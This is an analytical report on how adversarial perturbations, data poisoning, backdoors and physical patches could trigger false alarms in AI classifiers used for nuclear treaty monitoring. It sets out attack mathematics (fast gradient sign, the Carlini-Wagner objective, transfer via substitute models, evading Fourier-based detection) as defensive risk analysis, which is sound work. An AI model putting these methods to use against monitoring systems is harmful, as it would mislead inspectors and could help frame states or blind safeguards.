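# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning as Causes of False Alarms in AI Treaty Monitoring

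## How an automated monitor turns sensor data into an alarm

Treaty monitoring means checking whether states keep the agreements they have signed, especially agreements that limit weapons. The official term is verification, which United Nations bodies define as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations (quoted in Mittelsteadt, *AI Verification*, 2021).

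Most experience with verifying arms control treaties comes from nuclear weapons, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews it. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations with measurements and cameras. The United States and Russia counted each other's missiles by satellite and, under later treaties, by on-site inspection. The latest of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Bans on nuclear tests rely on a network of about 300 stations that detect the waves and airborne particles from an explosion.

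Here, a treaty monitor is a system of sensors and software that searches for evidence that a state is breaking an agreement. These systems gather more data than their staff can review, so software increasingly does the first sorting. Much of that software consists of classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign new data to categories such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle".

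Classifiers make mistakes by accident, but an attacker can also cause them. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. Data poisoning means adding or altering the examples from which the classifier learns. Either technique could in principle lead a monitor to report a violation that never happened. Most experiments have tested whether an attacker can hide something real, and their results do not necessarily apply to false alarms.

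### One observation, from sensor to accusation

In a hypothetical case, a state has declared one of its uranium plants shut, and a commercial satellite photographs the site. The camera turns reflected light into a grid of numbers, or pixels, each representing a square of ground. The width of that square is the image's ground sample distance. When it is half a metre, a lorry fills about eighty pixels. The satellite sends the file to a ground station, the satellite company corrects and packages it, and the monitoring agency downloads it.

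The agency's classifier then computes a score s = f(x), usually between 0 and 1, where x is the image's pixel values and f is the function that the classifier learned in training. A score of 0.87 for "vehicles at the loading bay" means that the image resembles, by the classifier's internal measure, the images that people labelled that way in the reference dataset, not that there is an 87% chance that the state is cheating. The reference dataset is the stock of labelled examples from which a monitor learns what a violation and ordinary activity look like.

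The operators set a threshold t in advance. If s is at or above t, the software raises an alarm, which in practice puts the image on an analyst's list. If s is below t, the image goes into an archive, where perhaps nobody opens it.

The analyst compares the flagged image with older ones, the state's declarations and whatever else the agency knows. Most alarms should end there, after a few minutes' work. If the analyst can't dismiss the alarm, the agency asks the state for an explanation and perhaps a visit. A governing body or a rival government might make an accusation only after that. An alarm that reaches a governing body can do lasting damage, even if inspectors later find the plant empty.

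Turning readings from inside a plant into an alarm takes slightly more steps. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Unattended Safeguards Monitoring*, describe a laboratory project for plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. They train one algorithm on a plant's past data to predict what a given processing step should produce. The difference between the measured value and this prediction is called the residual. A second algorithm, an isolation forest, checks whether the residual is normal. It splits the data at random until each point stands alone, and a point that needs few splits is an outlier. An overall threshold determines whether the outliers trigger an alarm.

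The method beat traditional statistical tests under some experimental conditions, and it worked very well when the team controlled systematic error, the constant bias of a badly calibrated instrument. That condition matters because a small steady bias can look like missing material, and anyone with access to the instrument can introduce one.

### Two kinds of error, and one dial

A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a violation where there is none. A false negative is a real violation that the monitor fails to report. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a monitor scores 10,010 images in a year, 10 of which show a real violation. The figures in the table are invented, but any imperfect classifier produces a similar pattern.

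| Threshold | Violations missed, out of 10 (false negatives) | False alarms, from 10,000 ordinary images (false positives) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 300 | 9 of 309 (3%) |
| 0.80 | 3 | 50 | 7 of 57 (12%) |
| 0.95 | 6 | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) |

At the lowest threshold, the classifier misclassifies only 3% of ordinary images, but 97 of every 100 alarms are false because violations are so rare. Nuclear-test monitoring has a similar setting. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) describes "event definition criteria", conditions that a set of signals must meet before the software lists a candidate event. These criteria control how many candidates reach the analysts, and whoever sets them has to balance catching valid events against letting in false ones.

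The best alarm threshold depends on whether the agency worries more about missed violations or false alarms, and the history of arms control gives agencies reason to worry more about missed violations. Baker reports no known major failure for the strongest monitoring system in each family of treaties, and the failures he lists for weaker systems are violations that inspectors missed, such as undeclared nuclear facilities. An agency that expects to be judged on missed violations has good reason to set its thresholds low and have people review the alarms and dismiss the false ones.

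The table's 3% false-alarm rate is an average over images that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker needs only one image to cross the threshold and can choose which one. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 cuts accidental false alarms sixtyfold. It may make deliberate ones only somewhat harder to cause, because the procedure that builds an adversarial example can keep adjusting the input until the score is high enough. A low measured false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor resists deliberate false alarms.

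### What the software does today

Surveillance video in nuclear plants is the most advanced use of automated monitoring. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras record between inspectors' visits, and most of the footage shows nothing happening.

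Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, are rolling out a tool that picks out periods when something relevant may have happened. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, built the tool. According to its account, *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the events for focused manual review from 700 in six months to 11. The Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters but gives no miss rate, so it is unclear how many relevant events, if any, were among the other 689.

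The design of that tool affects how someone might attack it. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) explain that no ready-made model recognises the objects that matter in safeguards, that these objects differ from plant to plant, and that labelling footage takes a long time. They therefore train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A general vision model, already trained on other images, turns each frame into a compact description, and a small classifier learns to use that description to answer a yes-or-no question about the area. The software chooses which frames an inspector should label and applies the labels to similar frames. The team tested the approach in a validation campaign at the inspectorates.

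Other tools are at an earlier stage. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) used a training exercise to try models that link images and text, so that a reviewer could search footage by typing a description. Participants liked the idea, but that is little evidence about error rates.

There is less evidence on satellite images. NEI Magazine's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said AI helps to analyse satellite imagery, among other things, in safeguards and that a human still has to check the result. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of an expert workshop in January 2025, recommends that the agency develop its own benchmarks to test how models analyse satellite images under safeguards conditions. This suggests that the agency does not yet have a settled record of how well they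 perform. The 2,800 images purchased each year also come to fewer than eight a day, which analysts can examine themselves. Automatic search matters more where a monitor has to search whole regions for undeclared sites.

Automatic processing has long been routine in nuclear test monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the sensor network and a data centre in Vienna. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) describes how software at the centre first compiles a list of events, which analysts then review under strict rules to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The analysts discard many of the listed events. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that the software sometimes combines unrelated detections from distant stations into one event that never happened. The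 role of modern machine learning is less settled, and the CTBTO's *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025) announced a conference session on how it could support the organisation's work.

### Whether an alarm has force of its own

A software alarm is not binding in any of these systems. The IAEA workshop summary states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The summary reports a discussion and is not a rule, although the agency intends it to inform its internal policy. Euratom's inspectors likewise keep control of each review's outcome.

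The test-ban treaty adds more steps between a detection and a consequence. An on-site inspection would be the final means of deciding whether an explosion was nuclear. A member state would have to request it and the Executive Council of the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, would have to approve it, according to a CTBTO release carried by Scoop (*Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*). These provisions do not yet apply because the treaty is not in force. Diplomacy around the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not come close to addressing how a detection should lead to a consequence. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, calls the talks there on AI "vague and overarching" and suggests that states begin with technical uses such as safeguards.

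Proposals to monitor limits on AI development itself come a little closer to an automatic trigger. Baker imagines a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its cyberattack ability reaches a set level on an objective benchmark, so that a test score would directly create an obligation. But he offers this as an illustration without endorsing it, and the verification he discusses relies on mechanisms built into specialised chips, which inspectors would confirm are present and intact.

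Mittelsteadt, who is concerned with AI in weapons such as drones, proposes continuously monitoring the faint electromagnetic emissions that a machine gives off as it runs code. A change in the emissions could indicate tampering, he writes, so it would be a reason to investigate rather than a finding. He does propose one default, that inspectors should assume any closed part of a system contains AI until someone shows otherwise. The two proposals date from 2023 and 2021, and later drafts for AI treaties may go further.

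When monitoring software passes over an event, its decision can already be final, because no one may look at the event closely. An induced false alarm, by contrast, always goes to a human reviewer. To succeed, it must fool the reviewer as well as the software, exhaust the reviewer, or do harm before the review is finished.

### Four places to interfere

An attacker can alter the scene, the emitted signal, the data in transit or the reference dataset.

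Altering the scene means changing what the sensor physically records. Decoys are the older method, and good ones fool people too. A newer method is the adversarial patch, a bounded, printable pattern that misleads a classifier or detector but looks merely odd to a human observer. A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object that is there, while an appearing attack makes it report one that is not, producing a false alarm. File integrity checks catch neither attack, because the camera has recorded the scene accurately. The practical obstacle is access, since someone has to place the decoy or patch on the monitored state's territory.

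Radar, radio receivers and seismic stations record waves, so an attacker can add waves of their own. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried by an aircraft or satellite, builds an image from the echoes of its own pulses, and a well-timed transmission from the ground can reach the antenna along with those echoes. The transmitter can sometimes be outside the monitored state. Seismic stations are harder to deceive this way because shaking the ground takes a lot of energy.

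An observation passes from the sensor to the classifier as a file or a stream of readings, which someone with access to the network or the processing can change. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) describes similar attacks on nuclear power plants, though not on treaty monitors. In one scenario, an attacker injects false readings of high turbine vibration and forces an emergency shutdown of a healthy reactor. In another, the attacker masks a failing coolant pump. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

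A cryptographic signature can show that a file changed after the sensor signed it, but not that the reading was false from the start. This is a concern in a case Shoman and colleagues mention, where an instrument that monitors enrichment needs accurate temperature and pressure measurements, which the plant's operator may provide.

The reference dataset is the furthest from any single alarm, and an attack there lasts longest. El-Khatib and Madani stress that a poisoned model keeps making errors until somebody notices and retrains it, whereas a falsified reading misleads only once. In their example, the attack again hides a problem, because the model learns to treat early signs of a fault as harmless. To cause false alarms, an attacker would instead teach the model that something ordinary counts as a violation. A subtler variant is a backdoor, an association planted by poisoning that makes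 the model err only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests.

Euratom uses a separate small model for each camera, which limits how far a bad label can spread between sites. Within one camera's model, however, a bad label can spread widely, because there are few labels and the software copies each one to similar frames.

### Who would want a false alarm

Most writing about deceiving monitors is about cheaters. Mittelsteadt defines spoofing as deceiving regulators to pursue forbidden activity, and a state that does this wants to avoid an alarm. At least two kinds of actor could want to trigger one.

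A rival might want to frame a compliant state to justify sanctions, win over allies or end a treaty it dislikes. Iran's dispute with the IAEA in 2025 shows that governments think a monitor's statements can help bring about an attack, whether or not they did in this case. No one in that dispute claimed that sensors had been spoofed. The National (2025) reported that Iran, which had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after its air war with Israel, accused the agency of aiding the Israeli and American attacks. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected this "vigorously" and said nobody could believe that an IAEA report would trigger military action. According to Iran International's *Iran says Grossi's remarks paved way for US-Israeli attack* (2025), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the next day that the consequences of Grossi's statements had "paved the way" for the attack.

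An attempt to frame a state with a false alarm can fail if the state lets inspectors see that the building is empty, so it works best where inspectors cannot go. In October 2025 the IAEA did not have full access to Iran's nuclear sites, and PBS's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025) describes IAEA chief Grossi drawing on satellite observation to say what was happening there. A monitor that has lost its inspectors and seals has less evidence to refute a false image.

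The other possible attacker is the monitored state, which may want to discredit the monitor. It is unusually well placed to do so because it controls the scene, knows what happened there, and can publicly prove an alarm false whenever that suits it. After a few such false alarms, it would have grounds to dismiss a genuine one. El-Khatib and Madani make a similar point about power plants, where both false and suppressed alarms erode operators' trust in their instruments. But every alarm invites questions, and a state with something to hide at one site may not want analysts studying the next.

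The same state might instead try to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms, which would work even if no one believed any of them. According to the account of the Kamchatka earthquake, the magnitude 9.1 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 put so many candidate events on the automatic list that the test-ban analysts could not carry out their interactive review at all.

A flood of false alarms would work less well against Euratom's video tool. Several hundred induced events in six months would only return inspectors to their previous workload, if the inspectorate has kept enough staff to handle it. The more worrying response to a flood is to raise the alarm threshold, because an attacker can then cause missed violations by producing false alarms. In the table above, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 removes almost all the false alarms but increases the share of violations that go unreported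 from one in ten to six in ten.

The monitored state seems to have an easier time than a rival manipulating what is at the scene. A rival has better opportunities to interfere with the emitted signal, the data in transit, and any reference data that comes from public or commercial sources.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of the model's internals, including its numerical weights, and can calculate how each change to the input would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the internals and has at most the model's outputs to work from. White-box results show the worst case, but black-box attacks are usually more realistic against a confidential monitor.

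El-Khatib and Madani cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who sent a model repeated queries, traced where its decisions changed, and built a working copy from its answers alone. With such a copy, an attacker can test manipulations offline, unobserved, for as long as they like. This method is harder to use against a treaty monitor because the monitor does not return a score to the state it watches. The state learns only whether an inspector has asked a question, perhaps months later, and cannot tell whether software or a person prompted it.

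The attacker's remaining option is to build a substitute model and hope for transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. The shortage of labelled data in safeguards may help the attacker, because inspectorates that cannot train large models from scratch start from pretrained ones, as Casado-Coscolla and colleagues do. If the pretrained part is publicly available, an outsider can study most of the system in detail, and only the small final classifier stays secret. Such an attack falls between white-box and black-box, and keeping the final classifier confidential protects the monitor less than it appears to.

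## How an optimised perturbation makes a classifier report something absent

Someone who holds a monitor's classifier, or a good copy of it, can turn the wish for a false alarm into a calculation. They start with an ordinary image x that shows no violation and look for a perturbation δ, a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values. They want the smallest δ that takes the score up to the alarm threshold t:

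minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≥ t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 (black) and 1 (white)

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out three common ways to measure the size of the change, ‖δ‖: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the summed squared changes), and the largest change to any one pixel. All three approximate what a person would notice, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. For example, a limit on the number of pixels still permits a few glaring dots, and a limit on the largest change permits a faint grain across the whole picture.

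The condition f(x + δ) ≥ t is hard to handle directly. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in image classifiers, replaced it with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a "loss" that falls as the classifier moves towards the answer they wanted. They repeated the search with different weights until they found the smallest change that still worked. The search uses the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss. The standard training algorithm for neural networks computes the gradient for all pixels at once, so anyone with the model can get it with little computation.

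### A linear example

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a raw score z. It converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of an empty yard gets a raw score of −2, so its "violation" probability is 0.12.

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so each pixel adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the raw score. Over 10,000 pixels, this adds up to 3, which raises the raw score from −2 to +1 and the probability from 0.12 to 0.73.

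Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel gets brighter or darker at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical total is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the probability stays at about 0.12. The attacker's perturbation makes the image look equally grainy to a person but moves the score a hundred times further.

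This example follows the general argument of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) that the largest possible shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel stays the same size. If the weights stayed at 0.01, changing each pixel by one brightness step would push the score of a 51,000-pixel image, roughly 226 pixels on a side, past a threshold of 0.50. In practice, weights tend to shrink as images get larger, so the shift grows more slowly.

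Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on images with random noise protects a network from adversarial images. Two networks trained this way misclassified 86% and 90% of adversarial images, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. A monitor's good record with haze and sensor noise is therefore no evidence that it would withstand an attacker.

The same arithmetic gives the price of a false alarm at different thresholds.

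| Alarm threshold | Raw score needed | Change needed per pixel | In brightness steps (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.006 | about 2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.020 | about 5 |
| 0.80 | +1.39 | 0.034 | about 9 |
| 0.95 | +2.94 | 0.049 | about 13 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 cut accidental false alarms sixtyfold in the earlier invented example, but the attacker needs a change only two and a half times larger. The low thresholds in the table are more worrying, because at 0.20 a change of two brightness steps is enough to raise an alarm over an empty yard.

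### From one step to many

Real image classifiers are neural networks, which stack many weighted sums with a bend between one layer and the next. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are nevertheless close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and they turned it into the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error:

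δ = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests of the fast gradient sign method on a standard set of handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits easy to read. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a similar network erred 87% of the time at ε = 0.1. A monitoring operator who filtered out low-confidence alarms might therefore still let such errors through.

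The attack works whether or not near-linearity is the right explanation for it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the linear account predicts that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same piece. In the tests they did not, and the networks bent more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The linear example is therefore useful for understanding how small changes add up, but it is a poor guide to the inside of a real network.

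A single step overshoots or misses when the network's response to its input curves sharply. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming the total change so that no pixel went beyond the limit. This worked better than the single step.

The attack that safeguards researchers later borrowed came from Carlini and Wagner. They went back to searching for the smallest change and tested many ways of writing the penalty. In the version reproduced in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker minimises

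‖δ‖² + c × max(highest raw score among the other labels − raw score of the target label, −k)

The second part of the objective shrinks until the target label beats every other label by a margin of k. After that it has no effect, so further steps can go towards making the change smaller. For a monitor that chooses between "violation" and "no violation", k acts as the alarm threshold. Setting k to 2.94 requires a "violation" score of 0.95.

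Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and theirs succeeded every time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they could make one well-known network misclassify images by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel's value. Wendt writes in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, that later methods can work without the gradient.

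### Any wrong answer and the wrong answer the attacker wants

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, so it is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.

Some wrong labels can be much harder to produce than others. When Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, it made the classifier report the easiest wrong label for an image 99% of the time, a randomly chosen one 51% of the time, and the hardest one 1% of the time. Their own attacks succeeded on all of them. The differences in success rate therefore reflect the weakness of a one-step attack as much as any property of the classifier, and an attacker with full access to the classifier and some time can close the gap by changing the image more.

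The risk of false alarms depends on how many labels the monitor uses. Consider a system that sorts buildings in satellite images into fifty types, one of which is "enrichment plant". An untargeted attack on a picture of a dairy will probably produce "brewery" or "warehouse", neither of which would raise an alarm. Published success rates for untargeted attacks therefore overstate the danger of false alarms in such a system, perhaps by a lot.

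When a classifier's only possible answers are "violation" and "no violation", every error on an innocent image is a false alarm. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that also had two labels, handwritten 3s and 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of normal images and on 99% of images altered with the fast gradient sign method. With an error rate that high, the attack must have turned nearly all the 3s into 7s and nearly all the 7s into 3s. Euratom's surveillance classifiers also choose between two answers, so the number of labels gives them no protection.

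### Inventing an object for a detector

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, while an object detector identifies objects and locates them, which makes it more useful for searching a wide satellite scene. Many detectors score thousands of candidate boxes at different places and sizes, discard those below a confidence threshold, and merge the remaining boxes that overlap.

A hiding attack has to push every candidate box that covers the object below the detection threshold, because a single box above it is enough for a detection. An appearing attack needs to raise only one box above the threshold, and the attacker can often choose the spot where that is easiest. But that box starts on bare ground with a score near zero, and it has to end up with the right label. Which attack is easier is hard to tell from these counts and scores alone. It depends on the threshold, since a low one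 makes appearing attacks easier and hiding attacks harder.

In video, an attack that hides an object must work in nearly every frame, but one that makes a false object appear can cause repeated false detections by working in only a few. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study for US military planners, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered a pattern that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. By the same arithmetic, a pattern that made the detector report an absent vehicle in only 1% of frames would produce a false detection about every 3.3 seconds. Both figures assume that errors in neighbouring frames are independent, which is doubtful, and an operator can remove most isolated detections by requiring an object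 to persist over several frames. That filter can't be used when a satellite takes only one still picture per pass.

Song and colleagues in 2018 and Zhao and colleagues in 2019 did the early work on both attacks that hide objects and attacks that cause false detections. The field's vocabulary reflects its greater focus on hiding. Researchers call attacks on a finished model "evasion", and Farrell's *Evasion Attacks*, a Sandia primer for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes an adversary "trying to hide something, or fool" a learning system. Zhang and colleagues distinguish stealth, which causes false negatives, from deception with decoys, which causes false positives. They study only stealth, partly because they had limited time and their sponsor preferred it.

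### Sandia's tests on safeguards images

The published test closest to treaty monitoring, Farley and Katinas's *Deep Deception*, uses pictures of uranium hexafluoride cylinders. Enrichment plants process uranium hexafluoride, and operators store and ship it in large steel cylinders, so an unexpected cylinder could be a sign of undeclared enrichment. Because real photographs from safeguards work are scarce, the paper uses Limbo, a database made up largely of computer-generated images that show cylinders at various angles among distracting objects.

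The trained model was highly accurate on unaltered images, but it misclassified every image in a subset altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though the changes were invisible to people. Attacks on images that contained more than one object of interest also succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner had already found a 100% success rate on ordinary photographs, and the Sandia test shows that safeguards images offer no special protection. The test does not establish that an attacker can make a classifier report a cylinder that isn't there. Farley and Katinas's summary counts misclassified images without separating cylinders the model missed from cylinders it reported in pictures without any, so the 100% can't serve as a false-alarm rate.

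A second Sandia demonstration, the slides *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), shows the attack on a classifier that looks for hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall, waisted kind that often stands beside a power reactor. A nearly imperceptible change to one picture switches its label from "Hyperboloid Cooling Tower" to "NOT Hyperboloid Cooling Tower". Another picture's label changes in the opposite direction, which appears to mean that the attack made the model report a tower where there was none. If so, this is the kind of false alarm that matters here, but it is a single example and gives no rate. It also concerns a label for a whole picture, not an object at a particular place.

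Farley and Katinas proposed a check based on the fast Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad shading to variation from one pixel to the next. A perturbation spread across every pixel may be invisible in the picture but stand out in the wave patterns, particularly the finest ones, where photographs of real scenes usually have little energy. Farley and Katinas showed that the check can detect attacked images, so an analyst puzzled by an alarm could run it on that image and learn that somebody had tampered with the file. But an attacker who knows about the check can add evading it as a condition in the optimisation, and Wendt observes that new attacks have quickly overcome most proposed defences.

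### What the analyst sees

The invisibility of these perturbations is a disadvantage for someone who wants a false alarm, because an analyst who opens the image to review the alarm will see an empty yard.

An invisible perturbation would therefore be a poor way to frame a state for a violation, but it could still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms or discredit the monitoring system.

An attacker who wants to frame somebody needs a picture that convinces people as well as the classifier, and there is a medical precedent for this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a Sandia presentation, contrasts this precedent with most of the early work on evasion, in which the attacker knows every internal parameter of the model and can alter any pixel by any amount as long as people don't notice. Kegelmeyer considers this unrealistic and asks researchers to specify an adversary's goal,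 knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy.

In the medical case, the attacker wants a particular patient to be misdiagnosed with lung cancer. The attacker plants malware in a hospital's network, intercepts the patient's scan, and uses an image-generating network to add a realistic tumour that fits it. Kegelmeyer describes this attack as "proven realistic".

The scan with the forged tumour looks like a scan of a person with cancer, so any competent detector or doctor should report it. The attack does not exploit a quirk of a classifier or require any knowledge of one, so the forged tumour is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. The equivalent in treaty monitoring would be a satellite image with a realistic cylinder or missile launcher painted into it.

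This comparison weakens the case for worrying about digital perturbations being used to frame a state. Changing pixels in a file requires access to the file, and anyone with that access could instead insert a forgery, which would take less knowledge and be more convincing. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, for AI systems in general, attackers who already have network access will often find ordinary cyberattacks more practical than mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues also set digital delivery aside, because an intruder inside a military network could do worse things than alter pixels.

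Adversarial methods have a clearer advantage when the attacker can alter the scene but not the image file. The pattern must then still work after being printed, exposed to weather and viewed from altitude, which is much harder than any condition in the Sandia tests.

### How much the attacker has to know

All the strong results above assume a white-box attacker. A rival state would more likely have to build a substitute model and rely on transfer. Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective the attack becomes at each step from the first situation to the second.

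A simple network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 73% of images correctly. It was then attacked with the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 images it had never seen, in tests that varied what the attacker knew. In all but the white-box case, the attacker trained a substitute model and built the attack on that.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
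| The training data and the network's design, but not the weights | 10% |
| The training data, but a wrong guess at the design | 16% |
| The design, but their own training data | 15% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |

Knowing nothing about the model made the attack only ten percentage points less effective. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the substitute model's training images to imitate an attacker whose pictures come from a different sensor, accuracy under attack was 20%, hardly better for the defender. They conclude that secrecy makes the attacker work harder, mainly by forcing them to collect and label their own data, and recommend protecting model parameters and training data first.

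The experiment has two limits as evidence about false alarms. CIFAR-10 is very uniform, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may have let the attacker build a substitute unusually close to the original. Nuclear plants each have their own objects and camera angles, so attacking a classifier of such images would probably be harder. The experiment also counts any wrong label as a success, whereas a false alarm requires a particular one. An accuracy of 18% means 82% of images got one of nine wrong labels. If the errors were spread evenly, any particular wrong label would come up for about 9% of images. An attack aimed at one label should do better than that, but Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

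Transfer is weaker in other experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, one normally and one partly on adversarial images. The normal network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples built against it but only 40.9% of those built against the other network.

Attackers can make a perturbation more likely to work on the real monitor by optimising it beyond the point where it fools their substitute model. Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence examples, for which the attacker's own model scores the target label far above the others, carried over from an unprotected network to a defended one. In the linear example, the attacker aims for a raw score well above the threshold on the substitute, so that the score may still clear the threshold if it is lower on the real monitor. This requires a larger change, which is easier to notice.

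These networks are far smaller than models that link images to text, like those Puyleart and colleagues tried on safeguards footage, and the percentages do not carry over to the larger models. Adversarial examples may still transfer to them, particularly where inspectorates build on publicly available models.

A false alarm has another drawback for the attacker that a hidden object does not, because it draws the defender's attention to the altered image. Zhang and colleagues point out that a campaign of decoys would give the defender examples for retraining, after which the same trick should stop working. That depends on a reviewer realising that the alarm was deliberate. A reviewer who takes it for one of the software's ordinary mistakes will dismiss it, and the attacker can use the method again.

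## Patterns on the ground seen by aircraft and satellite cameras

Printing, weather, the air and the camera itself all change a pattern meant to be seen from above before a classifier scores it. Researchers have tested such patterns from balconies and drones, nearly always to hide a vehicle. The physical evidence on patterns that make a classifier detect nonexistent objects in overhead images comes mainly from one desert trial, in which Zhang and colleagues at RAND counted both false positives and false negatives.

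### From the printer to the camera

A computer screen shows colours that ink can't reproduce. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than requested. Earlier teams had only penalised colours outside a generic list of printable ones, whereas Shrestha and colleagues restricted their adversarial pattern to colours their own printer could produce. In simulation, this restriction made the pattern more effective against some image models and less effective against others, so ink limits are not a reliable defence.

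Outdoors, sunlight and dust also change how a pattern looks to the camera. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes bright sun that put glare on the test vehicle and dust that distorted the pixel values of the patterns. Satellites often photograph sites at an angle, and in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, viewing angle mattered more than time of day. A pattern on a vehicle's roof made an image model miss the vehicle in 29% of views from within 10 degrees of straight above, but in none from more than 60 degrees from it, because a flat pattern looks much narrower from the side.

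The effect of the atmosphere is harder to judge, because the cameras in these field trials were never more than about 120 metres up. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, imitated bad weather by adding artificial snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves to photographs. Their patterns cut a car detector's scores by 71% in one scene and 88% in another in the original photographs, and by about 62% and 77% in the altered ones. Artificial fog on a drone picture only roughly approximates the full depth of the atmosphere, but the results suggest that weather weakens the patterns without cancelling their effect.

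Distance reduces the pattern's success more. In the same simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the roof pattern succeeded in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres up, but in 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

### Optimising over random conditions

Kurakin and colleagues made the first physical adversarial examples by printing altered pictures and photographing them with a phone. Du and colleagues report that the printing and photography weakened the attack. Athalye and colleagues devised the standard remedy, expectation over transformation, in which the attacker randomly changes the picture at each step of the optimisation, for example by turning, enlarging or brightening it, and searches for a pattern that works on average across these changes. Their best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. This error was a false alarm rather than a missed weapon,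 though the classifier saw the turtle from close up.
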